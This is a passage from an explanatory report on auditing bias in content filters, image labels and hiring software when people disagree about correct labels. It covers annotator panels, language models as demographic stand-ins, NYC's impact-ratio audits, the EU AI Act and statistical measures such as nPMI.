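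To reduce the gap, Singer and colleagues propose FairCrowd, an algorithm that adjusts the result of any vote. It takes the estimated probability that each item is toxic, then raises the cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other until the gap falls within a chosen limit, losing as little accuracy as possible. With two groups of equal size, the cut-offs might move from 50 percent to 60 percent for one group and 40 percent for the other. Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on synthetic data and two real datasets, one about toxicity. The method is practical for contested labels because checking the gap requires no ground truth.

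However, the limit on the gap treats equal shares as the standard. Singer and colleagues themselves prove that an annotator who treats identical items identically can still produce a gap, because the two groups' items may differ. If one group posts more abuse, closing the gap means mislabelling some posts. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) rejects equal removal rates for content moderation for this reason.

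### Experts with a written policy

Bakalar and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, describe a platform that pays people to decide whether posts break its bullying policy. An expert in applying the policy also judges a sample of the posts, and the expert's answers serve as the ground truth for checking the labellers.

A written policy gives everyone the same rule, and an identifiable organisation is responsible for it. It also lets an auditor separate two complaints that a vote would mix. The first is that labellers apply the rule more strictly to one group's posts, which the auditor can detect by comparing their labels with the expert's answers. The second is that the rule ignores how that group talks, which is a matter for the people who write the policy. Bakalar and colleagues describe the first as a problem of fairness in implementation and the second as one of fairness in policy, and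 they add a third level for the goals of the product.

Their way of checking the labellers avoids comparing false positive rates, because easy posts distort them. Suppose labellers wrongly remove 5 of a group's 100 harmless posts. If the group also writes 400 birthday greetings, which nobody would remove, the rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent although the labellers are no more lenient. Bakalar and colleagues instead use signal detection theory, a psychological model in which a person weighs the evidence about a post and removes it once the evidence passes a mental threshold. From the two error rates and the share of posts that break the rule, the model estimates how likely a violation has to be before labellers remove a post:

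threshold = 1 / (1 + c)

Here c is how many times worse it is to miss a violation than to wrongly remove a post, as implied by the labellers' decisions. Suppose a fifth of the posts in each of two groups break the rule. Labellers wrongly remove 5 percent of the first group's harmless posts and miss 20 percent of its violations, while both rates are 10 percent for the second group. By this model, they remove the second group's posts on weaker evidence, once a violation is 20 percent likely, compared with about 40 percent for the first group. The estimate assumes that the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves, which may not hold if many posts are truly ambiguous.

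However, the expert is an authority only on the rule. If the policy bans a slur in every context, an expert will correctly mark a gay man's affectionate use of it as a violation, and the audit will record no error. Experts can also misjudge other people's experience. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) cites research on simplified texts in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how much people with intellectual disabilities would understand.

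Bakalar and colleagues would send the complaint about the slur to the people who wrote the policy, who should consult specialists and people with experience of the harm. This is a reasonable division of labour, as long as someone who can change the policy listens. Their paper leaves the details of that consultation to later work, so the part that would answer the objection is the least developed.

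### The people concerned

People with intellectual disabilities should judge the simplified texts, since the only way to find out whether they understand a sentence is to ask them. Knowledge of a community can also matter when annotators interpret what its members write. *Dealing with Disagreements* describes a project on tweets about gangs in which annotators from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid workers. The volunteers were also more motivated, so their knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

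Standpoint epistemology gives a reason to listen carefully to women about kitchens, and it applies here too. The theory grew out of feminist philosophy and starts from the idea that what people know depends partly on their position in society. A cleaner who works in an office at night knows things about it that the manager never has to notice. The theory's supporters think that marginalised groups can come to know more than others about some matters, particularly how institutions treat them.

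This claim is narrower than "the affected group is always right". *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) stresses that a standpoint differs from the perspective a person has simply by belonging to a group. Membership makes a standpoint easier to reach, but a person also has to engage with the relevant social issues. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) adds that people achieve a standpoint by investigating their situation together with members of the group, that outsiders can achieve it too, and that the advantage it gives covers only certain subjects. Its example is a Black woman in the United States who has achieved such a standpoint and can therefore recognise patterns of behaviour that others miss.

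An auditor who accepts the theory has good reason to recruit people who have dealt with a particular kind of abuse, and to take seriously an insult that only they recognise. The theory doesn't justify treating one recruit as speaking for a whole group, or deferring to the group on unrelated questions. It also doesn't establish how to weigh one person's distress against another's freedom to speak, because knowing more about a harm does not determine what anyone may do to prevent it.

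It can also be unclear who is affected. A filter that wrongly removes a post mainly harms the writer, while one that misses an insult harms the person insulted and others who read it. Asking only writers would produce a lenient standard, and asking only targets would produce a strict one. A defender of this approach can recruit both, but then has to decide how many of each.

### Who gets asked

Munir and colleagues examined how researchers choose and combine annotators. They started with 30,897 papers published at seven conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 346 in which annotation was a substantial part of the work. Of these, 72.8 percent focused on the Global North, 10.1 percent on the Global South and 9.5 percent on both.

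The review describes projects that select annotators for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others, criteria that treat workers as interchangeable. Workers who fear losing their pay may then guess which answer the client wants. Many tasks also need a desktop computer, although about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. One study cited in the review found that in 42 percent of experiments, researchers excluded minorities after collecting the labels but before the analysis, because there were too few of them.

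Munir and colleagues call the usual way of combining labels a "consensus trap", because a project that rewards agreement will remove the people who disagree. They prefer methods that keep the spread of answers or have annotators explain their reasons and discuss them. They also warn about a newer practice in which a model proposes a label and a person only checks it, since people tend to accept a plausible suggestion.

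The geographical figures are the best-supported part of the review. It does not report how many of the 346 papers used majority vote or how often another method would have changed the result. Its claim that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective may be true of some datasets, but in the sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, the racial gap in agreement with the majority was small and the gender gap was not statistically significant. The review covers leading English-language conferences, so it may also miss community projects published elsewhere.

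### Keeping every answer

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue for "data perspectivism", which carries the opinions of the people who labelled the data into the model instead of reducing them to one label. They recommend it even for tasks usually considered objective. A major advantage is that it keeps the individual answers, which can't be recovered from a majority label, and anyone can still calculate the majority from them later.

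*Dealing with Disagreements* puts this into practice with a model that has a shared part, which learns to represent the text, and a separate output for each annotator. The researchers trained it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with at least three labels for most posts. A vote among the 18 outputs was slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, even at predicting the majority label, with F1 scores of 59.5 and 57.3 out of 100. One likely reason is that different people label different posts. Two posts may contain the same phrase but be labelled by groups who disagree about whether it is hateful, so the majority labels conflict even though each annotator was consistent.

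On six emotions from GoEmotions, however, the new model did better for two and worse for four, partly because some annotators had labelled too few examples to train their outputs. It was more dependable at estimating where people would disagree. On the Gab posts, the average variance among the outputs was .049 when the model predicted the majority correctly and .170 when it did not, out of a possible .25. A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to human moderators.

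Critics can object that a platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and that knowing 11 of 18 annotators would call it hateful doesn't settle which to do. Keeping every answer also keeps the careless and prejudiced ones. Perspectivists reply that a decision made at the end, with the disagreement in view, is easier to challenge than one hidden in the training labels. This reply is persuasive only if whoever makes the decision discloses the rule they used.

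### A panel of twelve

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, propose such a rule. The developer chooses a panel openly, and the software predicts what its members would decide. They built it with 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). In all, 17,280 people took part, and they had reported characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The method has four steps:

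1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's other ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. The developer fills twelve seats by description, for example six women and six men.
3. The software draws annotators at random who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

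Suppose a comment mocks women who play video games, and the model predicts an average rating of 1.5 from women and 0.7 from men. The last column assumes that individual ratings typically differ from their group's average by about one point.

| Seats | Calculation | Average | Verdict | Juries out of 100 that would say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 women, 8 men | (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 0.7) / 12 | 0.97 | Not toxic | About 45 |
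| 5 women, 7 men | (5 × 1.5 + 7 × 0.7) / 12 | 1.03 | Toxic | About 55 |
| 8 women, 4 men | (8 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 12 | 1.23 | Toxic | About 79 |

Giving one man's seat to a woman reverses the verdict. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest such change and show it to the developer. The last column shows that the first two panels are nearly tied and that who fills the seats matters almost as much as how the seats are allocated.

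Predicting individuals is also more accurate than predicting groups. On the 0 to 4 scale, the average error was .61 points for the full model, .81 for a version that used only people's groups, and .90 for an ordinary classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error was 1.12 with the ordinary classifier and .65 with the full model.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design panels, and analysed 16 of the panels. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the share they had among the original annotators, who were 74 percent white. On average, the panels' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments, mostly ones that had divided the annotators more than usual. Part of this difference may come from better predictions, because the comparison changed the model as well as the panel, although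 Munir and colleagues cite the figure as the effect of changing the panel. The study also has no independent evidence that the new verdicts were better.

Unlike a real jury, these jurors never meet, so none of them can explain a reference or change another's mind. The developer also chooses them, whereas in an American court both sides can contest the selection. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's own responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people challenge it.

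### Divided, prejudiced or outnumbered

Reserving jury seats for an affected group does not settle much if its members disagree, as they did about reclaimed slurs. Drawing the jury repeatedly at least exposes the disagreement, because the verdict will change depending on who is drawn. Munir and colleagues favour discussion among annotators, citing research in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71 percent and local experts resolved it by explaining the context to each other. Discussion should help when some people have information that others lack, but it may do little for two gay men who both understand a joke and disagree about whether strangers should be allowed to make it. In that case, an auditor can report the split but has no basis for saying what "the community" thinks.

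Reported offence can also rest on prejudice, as some of the men's objections to labels such as "lipstick" may have done, so it helps to ask people for their reasons. An auditor could give weight to "My colleagues would mock me", which describes a consequence that others can investigate, and none to "Men should not wear lipstick", which is a judgement about how other people should live. Because the auditor is then judging people's reasons, they should publish the criterion and apply it to every group's complaints, including those that seem sympathetic.

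Small groups have little influence when annotators are chosen at random. If 2 percent of annotators belong to a group and five random annotators label each post, fewer than one post in ten will have even one label from the group. Its members will form a majority on about one post in 13,000. Better recruitment or a reserved seat ensures that the group is heard, but a single juror in twelve will still usually be outvoted. Munir and colleagues propose giving experts from the community a final veto over software-generated labels. This is a strong protection but needs limits, because the veto could be used to keep posts up, which protects the community's writers, or to take them down, which protects its members from abuse.

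Grouping people by identity may be the wrong approach if those who share an opinion do not share a gender or race. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how much their labels agree. A panel with a member from each of these groups would represent the main ways of reading a text, which could include a prejudiced one.

### Language models as stand-ins

Because small groups are hard to recruit, some researchers ask a language model to answer in their place. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend this in *From Fallback to Frontline*, but only for estimating a group's average opinion. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question, and asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

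A model can estimate a group's opinion better than a sample of five members does without being very accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 women find a comment toxic. One woman can answer only yes or no, so her answer misses the true share by 40 or 60 points, with an expected squared error of .6 × .4 = .24. Averaging five women's answers reduces this to .048. A model that predicts 40 percent is wrong by 20 points, but its squared error is only .04. Averaging the answers of seven or more women would give a lower expected error than the model's.

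Models do worse when they have to reproduce the range of opinions in a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared 3,200 human participants with four models told to adopt one of 16 identities. The models misrepresented the groups and made their members seem too much alike.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how 23 models judge whether a text is intimate, offensive or polite. The researchers compared each model's predicted spread of answers on a five-point scale with real people's answers. When the prompt mentioned no identity, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group.

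Naming the rater's group improved the match between predicted and real answers for every group when the predictions came from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. With instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, it helped slightly for white raters and for men but made the match worse for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the match fell by .087 for Black women and by .074 for Black raters overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of .074 is roughly what would result if 30 percent of the predicted answers moved one step further from the real ones. Naming a minority group did not cause similar losses on politeness.

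This seems to have happened because the models followed a stereotype of each group. The table compares how far a group's average rating actually differs from everyone's with how far naming the group shifted the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +.052 | +.080 |
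| Offensiveness, women | +.003 | +.039 |
| Offensiveness, white raters | −.018 | −.026 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −.027 | +.029 |

Women found the texts no more offensive than everyone else did, but the models predicted that they would. An auditor who used such a model to check a filter could report that the filter fails to account for women's concerns, even though the women would disagree.

The study covers English texts and openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models might do better. Each text had only about six ratings, so very few came from any one group, although the main results were similar under a second measure. The study's findings are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues, who estimated averages and compared models directly with people only for groups defined by gender. A model may estimate women's average opinion better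 than three women can and still misjudge how Black women's opinions vary.

An auditor can find out which applies only by collecting enough real ratings from the group to check the model, which is hardest for small groups. Amin and colleagues accept that people are still needed for rare or very specific groups, and wherever taking part matters in itself. For example, a platform that has promised a community a say in its rules does not keep that promise by predicting the community's answers, even if the predictions are correct.

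## What do laws on bias audits settle, and what do they leave open?

A law can specify which calculation auditors must make even when people disagree about whether the result shows bias. New York City's Local Law 144 does this for software that plays a substantial part in deciding whom to hire or promote. Employers in the city may not use such software unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

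### The impact ratio

The formula comes from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 150 men and 120 women apply for a job, and the software recommends 60 of the men and 36 of the women for an interview. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is .30/.40 = .75. The reference standard is equal selection rates, regardless of the applicants' qualifications. Auditors have to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

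Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's is a sign of "adverse impact", which may lead to an investigation under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The women's ratio of .75 fails this test, but the sample is so small that three more recommendations for women would raise it to .81, enough to pass. If the software had no tendency to favour men or women, chance would still produce a gap this large about 9 percent of the time.

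The city law does not adopt the four-fifths rule or set any other pass mark, though its rules describe the calculation as consistent with the federal guidelines. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *The Rules of the City of New York* includes a worked example for software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, Asian women have a ratio of .33, with no comment on whether that is acceptable.

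In another example, software screened 2,571 résumés. Of the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, only Native American women had a ratio below four fifths, at .789. The software selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to .90. An auditor may leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. Leaving out such groups avoids alarms based on one or two people, but very small groups may never have a published ratio.

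### Harms that the ratio misses

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so software that rejects older or disabled applicants could have perfect ratios. They also leave out anyone whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, because the city does not let auditors infer these from other information.

If the software gives scores instead of recommendations, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00 for both groups, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

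The ratio also doesn't show whether the software measures anything relevant to the job. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that an audit may certify the wrong target if it starts after an institution has chosen one, as could have happened with the software that used health costs to represent health need. They want auditors to identify who chose the target and what alternatives those people considered.

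Even the required calculation can be hard to enforce. In comments published by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, asked the city to define an adequate audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Employers also have some discretion in deciding whether the law covers their software.

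### One vendor, 1,746 positions

An audit can also miss adverse impact by combining different jobs. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate a point from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
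| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | .60 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

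The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below .8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. They tested only positions where enough applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants.

| Result | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
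| Impact ratio, all positions together | .90 | .91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The first row matches the company's own earlier finding of no adverse impact. According to Fortune (2026), the new study disputes the question that pymetrics asked, not its arithmetic. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, and they recommend that auditors also assess each job separately. New York's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, and under the official answers the jobs need not be of the same type. An audit can therefore comply with the city law and still miss everything in the lower three rows.

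The figure of 25.9 percent is a share of applications from Black candidates, although Stanford's summary describes it as a share of Black applicants. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, also stresses that it does not mean a quarter of Black applicants suffered discrimination. Many applications to the affected positions succeeded, and others would have failed anyway. The 11,513 extra recommendations amount to about 7 percent of all applications from Black candidates.

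About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this made their count of adverse impact too low, since they could not test positions where few applicants reported their race. But people who report their race may differ from those who don't, which could shift the ratios in either direction. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Adverse impact can start an investigation without such a measure, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show the test is relevant and necessary.

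The study also found a harm that comparing groups would not reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 percent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. The models all used the same stored game results, which makes repeated rejection more likely, though some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for all four jobs. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. A person rejected four times could therefore have succeeded elsewhere, but might have had to apply to many more positions.

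### Undefined terms in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the company that developed the software, must examine its training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already forbids. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act has no equivalent of the impact ratio, but Article 10 also requires providers to look for gaps in the data and to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that used health costs to represent health need would have to state its assumption that costs reflect need, while a New York audit would not require this.

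However, the Act doesn't define "bias". It requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how closely they must match the population they represent. Nor is it always clear which population that should be. Suppose a company wants a system to screen applicants for engineering jobs, and women are 20 percent of its engineers, 30 percent of its applicants and half of the adult population. Article 10 refers to the people the provider intends the system to be used on, which favours comparing the data with the applicants. But if the company's past adverts discouraged women from applying, data that represent its applicants accurately will also reproduce the effect of those adverts. The Act also requires data to be as free of errors as possible, which is hard to check when people disagree about the correct labels.

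The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18283, a standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. It could give providers the definitions and procedures that Article 10 lacks. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A technical committee would then have made some of the choices that legislators left open, but people who reject its definition of bias could still object to the result.

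The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for providers of hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Ragnedda and Ruiu explain that the delay allows time to finish the standards and guidance.

### Job adverts on Facebook

Older discrimination law also applies to algorithms. In 2025, two European equality bodies used it to decide that a skew in who saw job adverts on Facebook was discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness had placed the adverts without targeting either sex. Facebook's system, which predicts who will respond to an advert, showed some mostly to men and others mostly to women, in line with gender stereotypes.

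In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex because its system showed adverts for typically female occupations mainly to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this. Later that year France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, also found indirect discrimination by sex.

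Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Nobody has to prove that Meta intended to exclude women. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job loses a chance to apply, even if the system correctly predicted that women click on such adverts less often. Under the decisions, this accuracy is not enough to make the pattern lawful, though someone defending the system could argue that showing adverts to the people most likely to respond is useful to employers and users.

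Neither body's findings bind a court, and the legal test doesn't specify what share of an advert's audience must be women. New York's audits would not have covered this pattern. The city law applies only once someone has applied for a specific job, and the official answers exclude software used to reach potential candidates or invite applications.

### Corrections that count as bias

A company that corrects a skew to satisfy one rule may break another. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on language models bought by federal agencies. These models must give truthful answers and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour ideological dogmas. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma, and defines it to include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Developers may not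 deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, and 10 of the engineers are women. A developer who thinks men and women should appear equally often might adjust the model until 50 are women, to remove a stereotype. Under the order, that adjustment could count as bias. Raising the number to match the share of women among real engineers would be easier to defend as accuracy, although the developer would be changing the same output for a similar reason.

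Supporters of the order argue that the government should not pay for models whose developers have secretly traded accuracy for a political goal. They point to an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Critics object that the order is not neutral because it singles out one set of ideas as dogma, and that companies afraid of losing contracts may stop correcting real stereotypes. The objection to altered historical figures is strong because the images can be checked against a factual record. No such record exists for an imaginary engineer, so calling the unadjusted model neutral also means choosing a reference standard.

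The same dispute now extends to the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the 1978 guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. For example, an employer with an impact ratio of .70 may be tempted to choose some applicants by race to reach .80.

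According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dispute this. They say the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on unjustified unequal effects as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on one justice's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a city that discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The majority in that case ruled that an employer may discard an exam for such a reason only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for the exam's unequal effects. This ruling limits the pressure the Justice Department describes, although a cautious employer may still feel it.

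The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to withdraw the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the withdrawal projected to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not repeal Title VII, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for unequal effects. New York's formula would also stay in place, but it takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal reporting form that the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish.

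Some corrections for bias were already illegal. Since 1991 Title VII has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, so a US employer could not use an algorithm like FairCrowd to raise the cut-off for one group of applicants and lower it for another. The employer can instead change the test for everyone, for example by dropping a game that lowers Black applicants' scores without helping to predict who will do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative, because they could not see how it developed its models.

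## How can an auditor reach a conclusion without an agreed ground truth?

New York's rules specify which ratio auditors of hiring software must calculate. An auditor of a content filter or a photo collection has to choose a calculation and defend it to people who may reject the labels behind it. The calculation is easier to defend if the auditor makes the main choices before seeing any results and then checks which conclusions still hold under other reasonable choices.

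### The claim before the results

The claim that a comment filter "is biased" is too vague to test. An auditor could instead write: "Among harmless comments, the filter deletes a larger share of those in the first dialect than of those in the second, so speakers of the first dialect lose more of what they write. We compare it with a filter that deletes the same share of harmless comments in both dialects, and we ignore gaps below 2 percentage points." This names the groups, the harm and the reference standard. Someone who would rather compare the filter with human moderators can object to the second sentence and still accept the measured shares.

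This approach requires the auditor to know which harms to look for, so it can miss a pattern nobody expected. If such a pattern turns up later, as happened with the ratings of lipstick on men, the auditor should report it as a lead and test it on new data.

The comparison also has to allow for how much the system's answers vary in general. Researchers often test a language model by changing one detail in a question, such as a patient's gender, and counting how many answers change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When the researchers left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the first figure looks like gender bias only to someone who expects a fair model never to change its answer.

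Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study, which had reported that models making treatment decisions react to patients' gender and style of writing. They compared each effect with that of a rewording of similar length, and only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about six. The same method can still detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. But it measures only whether a model is especially sensitive to gender. It doesn't establish whether that sensitivity is wrong, since some medical questions have different right answers for women and men.

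### Associations without correct labels

An auditor can look for skews before asking anyone for correct labels. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, take the labels that a model has given to a collection of pictures and calculate how strongly each one is associated with "man" and with "woman". The difference is the association gap:

gap(y) = A(man, y) − A(woman, y)

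Here y is a label such as "moustache", and A can be any measure of association. One option is normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI), which gave the 100 nurses a score of 0.22 or 0 depending on the other portraits in the collection:

nPMI(x,y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 pictures, half of them "man" and half "woman". It has also added "moustache" to ten pictures, nine of men and one of a woman. For "man" and "moustache", p(x,y) is .0009, p(x) is .5 and p(y) is .001, so nPMI is ln(1.8) / −ln(.0009) = .588 / 7.013 = .084. The same calculation for "woman" gives −.175, so the gap is .26. The model has added "smile" to 5,000 pictures, 2,900 of women and 2,100 of men. The table compares the gaps for "moustache" and "smile" under three measures.

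| Measure of association | Gap for "moustache" | Gap for "smile" | Which label looks more biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each gender's pictures with the label | .0016 | .16 | "Smile", by a factor of 100 |
| Pointwise mutual information, not normalised | 2.20 | .32 | "Moustache", by a factor of 7 |
| nPMI | .26 | .23 | Neither, by much |

The first measure favours common labels because a label on only ten pictures can't produce a large difference in shares. The second depends only on the ratio between the genders, so it favours rare labels. Dividing by −ln p(x,y) reduces the scores of rare labels more than those of common ones.

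Aka and colleagues found the same problem in the Open Images photographs. They ranked the labels by their association with "man" or "woman" under several measures, and each measure produced a different list of the 100 most gender-biased labels. Most measures picked out either rare or common labels, and only nPMI picked out both. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether an audit reports a gender bias in a particular label.

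This is a good reason to use nPMI for a first search, but a high score is not evidence of harm and may be due to chance. Among 1,000 labels that have no connection with gender and appear on ten pictures each, about 21 would still split 9 to 1 or more unevenly, and so look as skewed as "moustache". The method also uses the model's own labels without checking them, so a model that mistakes women with short hair for men will distort every gap. Aka and colleagues leave open whether nPMI works when there are only a few possible labels, as in loan decisions, and how its sensitivity compares with that of measures that use correct labels. An auditor can treat the highest scores as a shortlist for people to judge.

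### Two filters and three sets of labels

For a claim about mistakes, such as the one about deleted comments, the result depends on who labels the comments, as in the earlier example of two dialects. The auditor can calculate the result under each set of labels that can be seriously defended and report the full range of results.

Suppose an auditor checks two filters in this way, using three sets of labels: those from the majority of all annotators, from speakers of each dialect, and from specialists who apply a written policy. Each cell shows the false positive rate for the first dialect minus the rate for the second. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, assuming 400 harmless comments in each dialect under each label set.

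| Who labels the comments | First filter, gap in points | Second filter, gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of all annotators | 18 − 5 = 13 (8.7 to 17.3) | 18 − 5 = 13 (8.7 to 17.3) |
| Speakers of each dialect label their own | 20 − 11 = 9 (4.0 to 14.0) | 12 − 8 = 4 (−0.1 to 8.1) |
| Specialists with a written policy | 10 − 5 = 5 (1.4 to 8.6) | 7 − 9 = −2 (−5.8 to 1.8) |

The first filter makes more mistakes with the first dialect whichever labels the auditor uses. People who disagree about what is toxic can therefore agree that this filter treats the dialects unequally, though their estimates of the gap will range from 5 to 13 points. For the second filter, the choice of labels changes which dialect gets more mistakes. An auditor who had used only majority labels would have reported a 13-point gap for both filters and missed this difference.

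The intervals describe a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from checking a sample of comments instead of all of them. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ comments, the usual formula is:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

More comments make the interval narrower. With 100 harmless comments in each dialect instead of 400, the specialists' interval for the first filter would run from −2.3 to 12.3, and the auditor could no longer rule out a gap of zero. But more comments would not bring the three rows closer together, because the estimate in each row would converge on a different value. With 4,000 harmless comments in each dialect, the intervals for the second filter would be roughly 11.6 to 14.4, 2.7 to 5.3 and −3.2 to −0.8. The auditor would then be nearly certain that two of the label sets give a gap in one direction and the third gives a gap in the other.

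Averaging the three gaps, or merging their intervals into one, would hide how much they differ. The gaps of 13, 4 and −2 measure different things, and their average of 5 measures none of them. The raters are a sample too, and another group of speakers might have labelled some comments differently. An auditor can estimate how much the gap depends on the choice of raters by repeatedly drawing a random selection of them and recalculating it, much as the panel-selection software redraws its jurors.

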